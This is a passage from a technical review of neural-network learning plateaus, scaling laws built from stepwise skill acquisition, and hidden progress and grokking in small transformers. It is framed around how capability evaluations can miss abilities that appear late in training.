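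Yoshida and Okada then solved the equations for two student and two teacher units. When they held the average eigenvalue at 1 and spread the eigenvalues further apart, the plateau became shorter. When they kept all eigenvalues equal and reduced them together, the plateau became lower but also longer, and halving the eigenvalue would more than double its length. The average eigenvalue is about 15.9 for Iris and 0.112 for MNIST. They therefore warned that MNIST training may have a plateau so long and low that nobody notices it.

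Worschech and Rosenow put the effect of spread into a formula. They gave the covariance L distinct eigenvalues that fall off as a power law, in proportion to 1/l^(1+β) for the l-th largest, and held the total variance fixed. For large L and M, with as many student units as teacher units, the growth time is proportional to

M² / (ηL)

Doubling the number of distinct eigenvalues halves the growth time, and doubling the number of units quadruples it. (Saad and Solla's growth time rises only in proportion to the number of units because Worschech and Rosenow in effect divide the learning rate by that number.)

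L matters here because it determines how unevenly the variance is distributed. If we ignore chance correlations between the teacher's units, the growth time in their full formula is inversely proportional to the average squared eigenvalue. That average is 1 for unstructured inputs but about 40 for β = 1 and L = 100, so the growth time in the three-unit example falls from 217 to between 5 and 6. In a simulation with two units and 1,024 input dimensions, the plateau shrank as L increased and eventually disappeared.

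The end of training, however, becomes slower. After specialization, the error falls exponentially with unstructured inputs, but with a power-law spectrum it falls only as α^(−β/(1+β)) for a long stretch. If β = 1, halving the error takes four times as many examples. Worschech and Rosenow estimate β at about 0.3 for CIFAR-5m, a large set of small images, so halving the error there would take about twenty times as many.

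In *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in phase retrieval, the problem with f(x) = x² discussed above. When the inputs had a power-law spectrum, the network left its plateau sooner but then learned the low-variance directions slowly. The loss can hide this slow learning because it weights each direction by its variance, so a network can have a small loss when it has found only the high-variance part of the hidden vector. Braun and colleagues also tracked the average squared error in the weights, which treats all directions equally. This error stayed near its starting value until the loss had almost converged, and then began to fall.

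How long a particular feature takes to learn thus depends on where it lies in the data. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) gives an upper bound on the number of examples that SGD needs to find one direction, and the bound is inversely proportional to that direction's share of the total variance. The paper covers every information exponent k, but the simplest case is k = 1. In that case, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the bound is 10,000 examples for 10,000 unstructured dimensions, 100 for a direction with 1% of the variance, and a million for a direction with a millionth of the variance.

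Many real datasets have widely spread eigenvalues, so the long flat start in Saad and Solla's model poorly predicts the average loss on realistic data. But a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that no plateau remains. If an ability depends on a feature that accounts for very little of the variation in the data, its score could stay flat long after the average loss has dropped. All these results use inputs with a normal distribution or labels from an artificial teacher, so they can't show how often language models learn an ability this way.

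### Standard initial weights and wider networks

Language models differ from a committee machine in more than their data. They are much wider, have many layers, and use attention. Their training uses adaptive optimizers and starts from weights that aren't tiny. An evaluator who fine-tunes a language model starts from pretrained weights, which already encode a great deal of knowledge.

The last difference matters because many theories assume that the network's output is negligible at first, so each unit responds to the target almost independently of the others. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption for two-layer networks whose target depends on r perpendicular directions. The network still learned in stages. It first fitted the average answer, then found the space containing the r directions, and finally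 separated them. Up to logarithmic factors, the three stages end at times proportional to 1/r, 1 and r, so with 20 directions the separation takes roughly 20 times as long as finding the space.

Once the network has fitted the average answer, the total size of its weights is nearly fixed, so one part can grow only if another shrinks. This differs from the mechanism in which small overlaps grow independently. Weight first moves from irrelevant directions into the space spanned by the target directions, then from units that point between target directions to units aligned with one of them. The proof covers symmetric activation functions and a slightly modified form of gradient flow, but ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages in a test with 100 input dimensions, 20 target directions and 250 hidden units.

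*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies students with more squared units than their teacher. As with a single hidden direction, the extra units shorten the plateau only by a modest factor. Each unit aligns with the teacher independently during the plateau, so width helps mainly by making it more likely that one unit starts with an unusually large overlap with the teacher.

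### Depth

In a deep network, each layer with small weights weakens the signal from the input. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long the first plateau lasts when the first r layers are given weights of a small size ε and the remaining layers are given weights of ordinary size. The duration is constant for r = 1, proportional to ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and proportional to 1/ε^(r−2) for r of 3 or more. The total number of layers affects only the constant factors.

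With ε = 0.01 and constants left out, the times for two, three and four small layers are 4.6, 100 and 10,000. If ε is ten times smaller, they become 6.9, 1,000 and 1,000,000. The effect of initial scale, which is mild and logarithmic for σ_J in the committee machine, therefore becomes very strong when three or more layers start small.

Their networks also resemble the committee machine in what they learn first. When a teacher has several features, a single signal grows during this first escape, mixing all of them in fixed proportions, so the student doesn't learn them one at a time.

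These results apply to fully connected networks trained by gradient flow on targets that correlate linearly with the input (an information exponent of 1). Transformers also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer without weakening it. Yoshida and Okada cite earlier work in which skip connections removed the degenerate points in the loss that cause plateaus, and other work in which having several output units made plateaus milder. A language model has skip connections and an output for every token in its vocabulary, so Rawal and DeWeese's powers of 1/ε may greatly overstate its waiting times.

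### Attention

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each selecting which earlier tokens to use. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, treat the heads as members of a committee. Their network has to find the one token in a sequence that carries a signal, and the rest are noise. The signal is a mixture of hidden directions whose weights vary from one sequence to the next.

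The heads go through the same symmetric plateau as hidden units. At first they all move together toward the average signal, which takes a number of examples proportional to N, here the number of coordinates per token. They begin to specialize only after about N log N examples. In a simulation with two heads and N = 10,000, the heads found the average direction at time 1 and separated at around time 10. The separation time varied between runs because it depended on the random starting weights.

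The single-direction theory also extends to sequence models. In *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) define an information exponent for sequences and prove that it determines the number of examples needed in nearly the same way as for ordinary inputs. For many tasks, attention needs fewer examples than a fully connected network by a factor equal to the sequence length. Adding information about each token's position can lower the exponent but never raise it.

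Both studies train a single attention layer with plain SGD on artificial sequences. Their results make it likely that attention alone doesn't prevent plateaus, which also appear in experiments with small transformers. They don't give a waiting time for a model with dozens of layers.

### Adaptive optimizers

The symmetric plateau lies near a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Developers usually train language models with adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) cites evidence that adaptive optimizers can leave saddle points faster than plain gradient descent, because they even out the random noise in the gradient across directions.

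The advantage may have limits. *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon* (2026) considers saddles at which noise outweighs the signal for most weights. It derives a minimum escape time for AdamW that grows with the square root of the number of weights. Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole, avoids this dependence. The two findings are compatible because AdamW could be faster than plain gradient descent but slower than Muon.

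The effect of data structure also depends on the optimizer. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) reports that when inputs vary more in some directions than others, one step of plain gradient descent can move the weights in a direction poorly aligned with the target, even with a large dataset. In the equations of Braun and colleagues, uneven variance acts like a larger learning rate along high-variance directions and a smaller one along the rest. An optimizer that rescales the gradient in the opposite way would counteract this, so the fast escape and slow finish found for SGD may not occur with it.

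### A pretrained starting point

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which may already be fairly close to the target. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses a single-index model to study a strong network that learns from a weaker one's labels. It treats pretraining as the warm start that lets SGD escape the noise of a high-dimensional search.

The plateau-length formula gives a rough estimate of how much pretraining could shorten the plateau. With N = 10,000 and σ_J = 0.01, a random start has an overlap of about 0.0001, and the plateau lasts 9.2 growth times if D is left out. If pretraining had already raised the relevant difference between units to 0.1, only 2.3 growth times would remain. The reduction is larger for a single direction with a high information exponent, and an initial overlap that doesn't shrink with the dimension removes the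 long search altogether.

How much pretraining shortens the wait depends on whether it taught the model features that the new task uses. If it did, a calculation that assumes random starting weights would greatly overestimate the number of fine-tuning steps needed. Otherwise, the overlap with the missing feature may still be close to zero, and the wait could be about as long as for an untrained network. An evaluator usually can't tell which case applies, because measuring the overlap requires knowing the feature in advance.

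## How many separate jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve

After an early phase of training, a language model's average loss usually falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of training steps, rather than staying flat and then dropping. Loss falls in a similar way as models and datasets grow, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. These smooth curves are compatible with sudden learning if a model learns a great many separate things, each after its own plateau, and the plateaus end at different times.

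### A sum of single-index tasks

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that this happens in a two-layer network trained by online SGD. Their target is a sum of P single-index tasks, which stand for separate skills:

y = a₁f(x·v₁) + a₂f(x·v₂) + … + a_P f(x·v_P)

The weight a_p determines how much skill p contributes to the answer. To get a scaling law, the weights are chosen to fall off as a power law, in proportion to p^(−β). With β = 1, skill 100 has a hundredth of the weight of skill 1.

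A smaller weight makes a skill slower to learn. The slope that turns a hidden unit toward v_p is proportional to a_p, so halving the weight doubles the length of that skill's plateau. The network therefore learns skill p at a time proportional to p^β. A smaller weight also makes the skill matter less to the loss, because learning it lowers the squared error by an amount proportional to a_p², or p^(−2β). After n skills, what remains is the sum of all the later squared weights. For a long list of skills and β above 1/2, this is approximately

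remaining loss = n^(1−2β) / (2β − 1)

By time t, the network has learned a number of skills proportional to t^(1/β), so the remaining loss is proportional to t^(−(2β−1)/β). When β = 1, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/t.

This calculation treats the skills as if a separate network learned each one. The hard part of the proof is showing that a single network behaves almost the same way, which requires strong assumptions. The hidden directions must be perpendicular to one another, and the inputs must be independent standard normal variables, with far more dimensions than skills. The function f must be even and have an information exponent above 2, which gives every skill a long plateau. The network's weights must start out extremely small, so that its hidden units hardly affect each other while they are aligning with the hidden directions. Once a unit aligns with one direction, it grows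 and cancels that skill's part of the error, so the loss no longer pushes other units toward that direction.

Under these conditions, the network makes almost no progress on a skill until shortly before that skill's learning time, then learns it nearly completely. Random initial overlaps shift these times somewhat, so the network doesn't learn the skills exactly in order of their weights. Ren and colleagues also ran a simulation with 1,024 skills, 2,048 input dimensions and β = 0.8, using gradient descent on the average loss. The lowest loss reachable with a given amount of compute fell as a power law in compute, slightly more steeply than the theory predicts.

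Later work suggests that separate jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve even without some of the assumptions that simplify this proof. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) found a power-law loss with f(x) = x², whose information exponent is 2 and whose plateaus are much shorter. In *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026), Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues studied a target with several layers and a learning method other than SGD. Each feature still had a sharp threshold, at a number of examples inversely proportional to the square of the feature's strength. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) calculated a similar series of jumps for the statistically best possible learner, so the jumps aren't specific to gradient descent.

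### The hundredth skill

Suppose β = 1, the list of skills is endless, and the network learns skill 1 at step 1,000. It then learns skill 2 at step 2,000, skill 3 at step 3,000, and so on. The table gives the loss as a percentage of its starting value.

| Skill | Learned at step | Loss just before | Loss it removes | Fall in the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 61% | 61% |
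| 10 | 10,000 | 6.4% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 0.006% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.061% | 0.00006% | 0.1% |

The first drop is obvious on any plot. But after the network has learned skills 1 to 99, learning skill 100 removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, a drop that is barely visible on the curve. On a test of skill 100 alone, the network still goes from complete failure to near-perfect answers. For other values of β, skill n removes about (2β − 1)/n of the remaining loss, which is 0.2% for skill 100 if β = 0.6 and 3% if β = 2.

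The total loss also gives no sign of the skills that come next. At step 100,000, the model is only 5,000 steps from learning skill 105, but that skill's part of the loss has hardly changed, just as with a single hidden direction near the end of its plateau.

### Earlier versions based on frequency

The idea is older than this proof. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that networks learn indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta. In their model, the nth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to n^(−b), where b is above 1. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the network learns the nth skill at a time proportional to n^b.

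"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested whether separate jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve, using 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to determine whether the sum of three bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even, with a different set of three bits for each task. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss over all tasks followed a power law.

Michaud and colleagues had no equations for how a network would come to learn skills in this order. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, gave a simplified model in which each skill's strength follows an S-shaped curve with an exact formula. The skills are built into the model and training only scales them up, so it leaves out the search for hidden directions. To compensate, Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a real two-layer network learning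 a single skill. The model then predicted when a network trained on five skills would learn each of them. Ren and colleagues derived the search itself, in a network that starts with no knowledge of the skills.

### What a fixed budget misses

In the model of Ren and colleagues, the number of skills learned by time t is proportional to t^(1/β). Suppose an evaluator tests a network at time T and training then continues to r times that budget. The number of skills grows by a factor of r^(1/β), so the share of the final skills that were absent at the test is

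missed share = 1 − r^(−1/β)

In the example above, a network tested at step 100,000 has 100 skills. At step 110,000 it has 110, of which 10, or 9%, are new. The table shows how this share changes with β.

| β | 10% more training | Twice the training | Four times the training | Fall in the remaining loss when training doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% | 69% | 90% | 21% |
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
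| 2 | 5% | 29% | 50% | 65% |

These figures are calculated from a toy model and are not estimates for language models, whose skills nobody knows how to count or weigh. When β is small in the table, the loss falls slowly and the missed share is large, because the network is acquiring many skills that each contribute very little to the loss. A flattening loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the network has stopped gaining abilities.

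Two models in this family can have loss curves with the same slope but different missed shares. Suppose the remaining loss is proportional to t^(−0.1), so that doubling the training lowers it by about 7%. In the version of Ren and colleagues, this slope requires β ≈ 0.53, and 73% of the skills present after the doubling are new. In the frequency version, it requires b ≈ 1.11, and 46% are new. The shares differ because a skill's effect on the loss is proportional to the square of its weight in the first version and to its frequency in the second.

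The formula also assumes a constant learning rate. Ren and colleagues point out that someone who knows the budget in advance can choose a larger rate when aiming for fewer skills. Weak skills need smaller steps, so reaching skill p takes a time proportional to p^(2β) instead of p^β, and the missed share becomes 1 − r^(−1/(2β)). With β = 1, that is 5% for a budget 10% larger, 29% for a doubled budget and 50% for a fourfold one. These percentages compare two separate runs, each with a learning rate suited to its own length, rather than two points in one continued run.

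The missed share also differs from the chance that further training overturns a particular negative result, which depends on how many skills remain unlearned. If the network has learned 100 of 1,000 skills when it is tested, 900 tests come out negative. Training 10% longer reverses 10 of those results, or about 1%, and doubling the training reverses 100, or 11%. If there are only 200 skills, training 10% longer reverses 10% of the negative results, and doubling the training reverses all of them.

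These counts treat all skills as equally important, but the training loss gives them different weights. A test misses the skills that matter least to the loss, which may still be important to an evaluator. In this model, a dangerous ability that helps predict very little of the training text would be learned late.

### Late or never

In the model of Ren and colleagues, a network's width limits how many skills it can learn, however long it trains. Each skill needs its own hidden unit, so a network with m units can learn about m skills (ignoring logarithmic factors). The remaining skills add a permanent floor to the loss, proportional to m^(1−2β). The earlier models also limit the number of skills a network can learn. Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, and in the equations of Nam and colleagues the skills that don't fit add a constant to the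 loss.

Suppose two networks in the β = 1 example have room for 100 and 1,000 skills. At step 100,000 they have learned the same skills, and their loss curves have been identical so far. Both have failed a test of skill 150 throughout training. The wider network will learn that skill at step 150,000 and the narrower one never will, but this difference can't be seen in their curves up to step 100,000.

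Another 50,000 steps would separate these two networks, because the wider one's loss would fall from 0.6% to 0.4% of its starting value while the narrower one's stayed level. But even a long flat stretch in the total loss doesn't prove that a network has no room for more skills. Suppose the weights don't follow a smooth power law, and the next skill after the hundredth has a thousandth of the weight of skill 1. The network would learn that skill at step 1,000,000. For the 900,000 steps before that, its loss would barely move, like the loss of a network with no room left.

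Like limited width, a large learning rate or a shortage of data can prevent a network from ever learning some skills, rather than just delaying them. With a learning rate chosen for a short budget, as above, the steps can be too large for the network to learn the weaker skills, however long it trains. It would need a smaller learning rate as well as more time. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the frequency version to describe training that repeats a limited dataset, and assumes that further passes do not add rare skills that the data lacks. In that setting, the size of the network and the amount of unique data jointly limit how many skills it can learn.

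### Evidence from language-model losses

*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that step-like drops can add up to any curve that keeps decreasing, so the total loss can't refute the additive picture. A smooth power law alone isn't evidence for it either. Testing it requires measuring the separate parts that the total loss averages together.

Michaud and colleagues looked at the loss on individual tokens in a family of language models with about 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory would suggest. On most, it improved at several sizes. They suggested that predicting a typical token draws on several skills, but said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Gradual learning would be a simpler explanation for the same curves.

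In the largest direct test, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of text and code and tracked its loss on a fixed set of validation tokens throughout training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the middle of the drop as the token's learning time. A given token's loss usually dropped at a similar time in separate runs. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law.

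Wang and colleagues then replaced every token's drop with one average shape, placed at that token's learning time, and closely reproduced how fast the total loss fell. The method also worked when they varied the amount of data or model size, in more than a hundred runs with up to 6 billion parameters. Loss tended to drop first on tokens from books, papers and general web pages, and last on tokens from code. The median size of the drop in every kind of text was within 5% of the overall median, which fits the frequency version better than a version in which later skills have smaller effects wherever they apply.

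This is good evidence that different parts of the loss fall at different times, but weaker evidence that they fall in jumps. The fitted curve can be steep or shallow, so a gradual decline can also fit well. Wang and colleagues use the curve to pick out the main drop in noisy data and don't claim that it describes the exact dynamics. Tokens also don't correspond one-to-one with skills. Many tokens may depend on one ability, and an ability that an evaluator cares about may need many kinds of token. Some tokens remained unlearned at the end of the run, and their curves don't show whether more training would have been enough to learn them.

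Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, addressed the problem that predicting a single token can require several skills. They split the change in each token's loss into parts due to movement of the weights in different directions, then grouped tokens whose parts changed together. In a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, 97% of the tokens in one group involved carrying a digit, compared with at most 51% when tokens were grouped by ordinary loss. About a third of the groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia had similar hidden changes connected with particular grammatical constructions. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the method needs very frequent checkpoints.

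Other evidence goes against the assumption that skills add up. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss abruptly starts to fall more slowly early in training, in models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. The main cause was that deteriorations on some tokens increasingly cancelled improvements on others, whereas in the additive model progress slows because the remaining skills are weaker or rarer. Net improvement was about half of the total change in token losses before the slowdown and only about 5% afterwards, a tenfold reduction, while the average size of the changes shrank by a factor of only 1.5. A nearly flat loss can therefore conceal large improvements and deteriorations, and the missed-share formula has no term for abilities that get worse.

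Skills may also depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the quanta picture for usually treating skills as independent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) extended the picture to skills with prerequisites. With 64 independent tasks, its results matched the quanta picture without prerequisites. Each task's loss dropped sharply, more frequent tasks tended to come first, and the weighted average loss had a drop 22.6 times broader than the typical task's.

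Minniti and colleagues then combined pairs of simple tasks into harder ones. On one combined task, the loss levelled off at an intermediate value after the network learned the first part, and fell again only when the network learned the second. In another experiment, changing how often the harder tasks appeared in the data reversed the order in which the network usually learned the simple and harder tasks. So a skill's own weight or frequency is not enough to predict when the network will learn it. The researchers have not yet tested their version on natural language, where the prerequisites of most abilities are unknown.

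## What small transformers do during a plateau

What happens inside a network during a plateau is easiest to study when the network is small and learns one artificial task with a known solution. Researchers can check which parts of the solution the network has already learned while the loss is still flat, and change those parts by hand to see whether the plateau gets shorter. They call a quantity a progress measure if it changes during the plateau while the headline score does not. Such a measure helps an evaluator only if someone could have built it before any network had learned the task.

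### A moving-window sum

Gopalani and Hu trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to copy the first of sixteen numbers and add each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The head has to pick out the one or two inputs that each output depends on, and a small fully connected network, the MLP, then has to combine them.

Within about 50 steps, the transformer began to repeat its outputs. About 80% were the same as the next one, compared with about 6% in correct answers. Its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each position, became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). The first output was the exception, because the network soon learned to copy that number. Neither pattern existed before training, and the states became parallel only after passing through the attention layer.

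Attention improved gradually. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that fell on the correct positions, which rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run. It rose noticeably even between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved. Repetition and similarity declined over the same stretch.

The network also learned partial solutions to other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, it first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. When rearranging a sequence, it first gave the right numbers in the wrong order. The loss did not plateau on a task that only required repeating the first number. Gopalani and Hu saw the same plateaus with more layers, more heads and standard softmax attention, and found similar repetition early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

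### Changing the attention by hand

Gopalani and Hu tested whether slow attention learning causes the plateau by multiplying the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. When they multiplied it by 10 from the start, the network converged sooner, and the similarity of its hidden states peaked at only about 0.6. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer.

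They also transplanted parts of a trained network into a new one. When they froze the attention and embedding weights at their final values and trained the rest from random weights, the plateau nearly disappeared. It remained when they supplied only the final MLP, or only the final embeddings and output layer. For this task, then, the network spends most of its training time learning what to attend to and learns the arithmetic quickly.

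An evaluator could have built the attention measure for this task in advance, because the task's definition specifies which inputs each output needs. This is harder for a two-layer network that counts how often each number occurs. Gopalani and Hu tracked only its first layer, where a clear pattern consistently appeared, which they could learn only by examining trained networks. For an ability such as finding flaws in software, nobody can list the positions the model should attend to.

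Repetition and similarity can be measured without knowing the solution, though they are ambiguous. In the rearrangement task, repetition had fallen by step 100, but the model next learned only the partial solution, with the numbers in the wrong order. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, found a transition in the words produced by a 3.6-million-parameter model that its loss curve did not show. Counting correct words doesn't require understanding the network's internals, but it detects an ability only after the model has acquired it.

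### How the wait grows with the size of the task

The theory of plateaus predicts how waiting times grow with task size, so the most direct test is to vary that size. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) did this in *The emergence of sparse attention*, using sequences of T tokens, where each token is a list of d random numbers. The right answer is a fixed linear function of the last token only, so a simplified attention layer has to learn both the function and which token to use.

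Let w be its progress on the function and a the extra attention it gives to the last token. Both start at 0, and at first they follow

dw/dt = (1 + a) / (T√d)

da/dt = w / (T√d)

Attention can't improve until the layer has learned some of the function, and the function is slow to learn because the relevant token at first gets only 1/T of the attention. Each then speeds up the other, which produces exponential growth. For large T and d, the loss falls by a fraction ε after

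t = (T√d / 2) × ln(2εT√d)

In simulations of this simplified layer, the length of the plateau was proportional to T^0.99 × d^0.49, very close to the predicted T√d. Zucchet and colleagues then trained real transformers and fitted the same kind of power law. The table uses their exponents to show how many times longer the plateau becomes.

| Network | Optimizer | Doubling the length T | Doubling the dimension d |
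|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified attention layer | gradient flow | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| One-layer transformer | SGD | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| One-layer transformer | Adam | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Two-layer transformer | Adam | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Four-layer transformer, recall task | Adam | 4.8 | 1.7 |

In the recall task, the network reads pairs of symbols and must give the partner of one symbol. T is the number of pairs and d is the number of different symbols. The factor of 4.8 may be large because the network has to learn two attention patterns together.

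The power laws fit well in every row, so plateau length grows regularly with the size of the task, but the exponents differ from those of the solvable model. Increasing d eightfold makes the simplified layer's plateau 2.8 times as long and the two-layer transformer's 15 times as long. Small details of the task also affect plateau length. When the relevant token was always in the same position, doubling T made a transformer's plateau only 1.2 times as long, instead of 1.5 times. On the hardest versions, Adam was almost a hundred times faster than SGD.

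An evaluator could still fit a power law to small versions of a task and extrapolate to larger ones, without looking inside the network. This requires a task that comes in graded sizes, the same training setup for every size, and small versions that the network learns within the budget. Even Zucchet and colleagues, who tried to set budgets well beyond the expected drop, found that the drop sometimes came after their 50,000-step budget had run out.

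Repetition in the data shortened the plateau. In the simplified model, placing one fixed token in the relevant position in a fraction p of the examples divides the plateau length by √(p²d + (1−p)²), which is about 1.8 when d = 256 and p = 0.1. In the recall task, showing the relevant pair several times in each sequence made learning up to four times faster, but too much repetition taught the network shortcuts that failed on ordinary sequences.

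Baherwani and colleagues followed up the attention experiments in 2026 with a task about rows of coloured cells. Each cell's next colour depends on three neighbouring cells, according to one of 256 rules that the network has to infer from earlier rows. Longer rows lengthened the plateau multiplicatively, and with 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing the attention toward the correct cells shortened the plateau to about 100 steps, whatever the row length. Changing the number of rules or colours had no effect on the plateau.

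The intervention shows that the architecture can represent the solution and learn it quickly with help, but not that the network would eventually have found it alone. The length of the plateau reflected how hard the right cells were to find, not how complicated the rules were, so how hard a task looks to an evaluator may be a poor guide to how long the plateau will last.

### Sparse parity

An older experiment popularized the idea of hidden progress. It used a sparse parity task, in which the input is n random values of +1 or −1 and the answer is the product of k of them, but the network isn't told which k. A guess that includes only some of the right positions does no better than chance, so accuracy doesn't measure partial progress.

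In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task with fresh examples at every step. For n up to 30 and k up to 4, all of them could learn it within 100,000 steps, although the transformers needed larger batches and Adam. Most learning curves were flat for a long time and then dropped. In wide networks with a polynomial activation function, however, the error fell from the start.

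Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient contains a faint signal from the beginning. For a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, the average gradient differs between relevant and irrelevant positions by an amount proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting a difference that small takes about n^(k−1) examples, the same power of the dimension as in the d^(k−1) law for one hidden direction. If SGD had been finding the answer by chance, some runs would have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials.

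They also proved that the visible improvement comes late in a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums. For k of 3 or more, the share of training that remains once the error has fallen from 50% to 49% is at most of order (n/k)^(1−k/2). Ignoring constants, that is 1% for n = 400 and k = 4. In the experiments, the power law broke down as n grew because its exponent increased, so extrapolating from small versions would have predicted too short a wait.

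The progress measure was the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It rose during the plateau, and it distinguished real learning from training on random labels. An evaluator could compute it from two checkpoints without knowing the hidden positions. But this network had only one task to learn. A language model's weights change for many reasons at once, so a large change would not indicate which ability was developing.

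### Grokking and repeated data

When Barak and colleagues gave the network a limited set of examples to reuse on the same parity task, it instead memorized those examples first and gave correct answers to new ones only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had already seen this behavior in small transformers that learned tables of arithmetic, and named it in *Grokking*.

The best-known example in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" is a transformer trained on half of all divisions modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half took nearly a million steps to reach that level and improved very little before step 100,000, when most of the paper's other experiments stopped. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y, no network generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the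 possible examples.

Less training data meant a longer delay. In a task about combining permutations, when about 25–30% of the table was available for training, removing one percentage point of the table raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by five to eight.

Grokking and an online-SGD plateau produce similar test curves but have different causes. On an online-SGD plateau, the training loss is still high, and that error drives learning. A network that is about to grok has almost no training error left, so something else must drive learning. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), this was weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favors a general rule over memorized answers if the rule can work with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some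 other form of regularization, the paper's networks did not grok. With enough data, the gap between training and test loss vanished, but both still fell sharply only after some delay, so more data can turn grokking into an ordinary plateau.

The theory of escape times under online SGD does not cover this second delay. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) derived separate formulas for the delay's length in a solvable model and found that initialization, weight decay and sample size can produce similar curves through different mechanisms.

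Grokking would matter most to evaluators who fine-tune a model on a small dataset and stop once it answers every training example correctly. There is little evidence that grokking happens in practice. *Grokking* found the effect mainly when there was barely enough data, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

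### A measure taken from the finished network

Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of all pairs. The model turned each number into a rotation around a circle and added numbers by combining rotations, using five frequencies. The researchers measured restricted loss by keeping only the parts of the output at these frequencies, and excluded loss by removing only those parts and computing the loss on the training examples.

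The measures showed three periods of training. The network memorized until about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). From then until epoch 9,400, ordinary training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to rely on the rotations. Test loss dropped only after that, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. At epoch 9,000, the general method was largely in place, but the network would still have failed a test on new pairs.

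No evaluator could have built these two measures in advance, because the five frequencies come from the finished network's weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers usually analyze the completed mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Zucchet and colleagues call this a significant limitation. Nanda and colleagues also say that they had no way to predict when the transition would come.

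### Attempts at a real forecast

Some recent work looks for warnings that don't depend on the solution. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) updates a model's weights on one batch of training data and then another, and repeats this from the same starting point with the batches in the opposite order. The distance between the two resulting sets of weights, scaled by the size of the updates, shows how strongly the loss surface curves. This quantity rose before generalization in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on a task of turning commands into actions, and in all 15 on a task of tracking nested brackets.

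The signal came very early, which makes it less useful for predicting when grokking will happen. At slow learning rates, 90–97% of the wait came after the signal, so grokking could happen at 10 to about 33 times the step at which the signal appeared. The signal's success in runs that grokked also doesn't show how often it would appear in runs that never grok.

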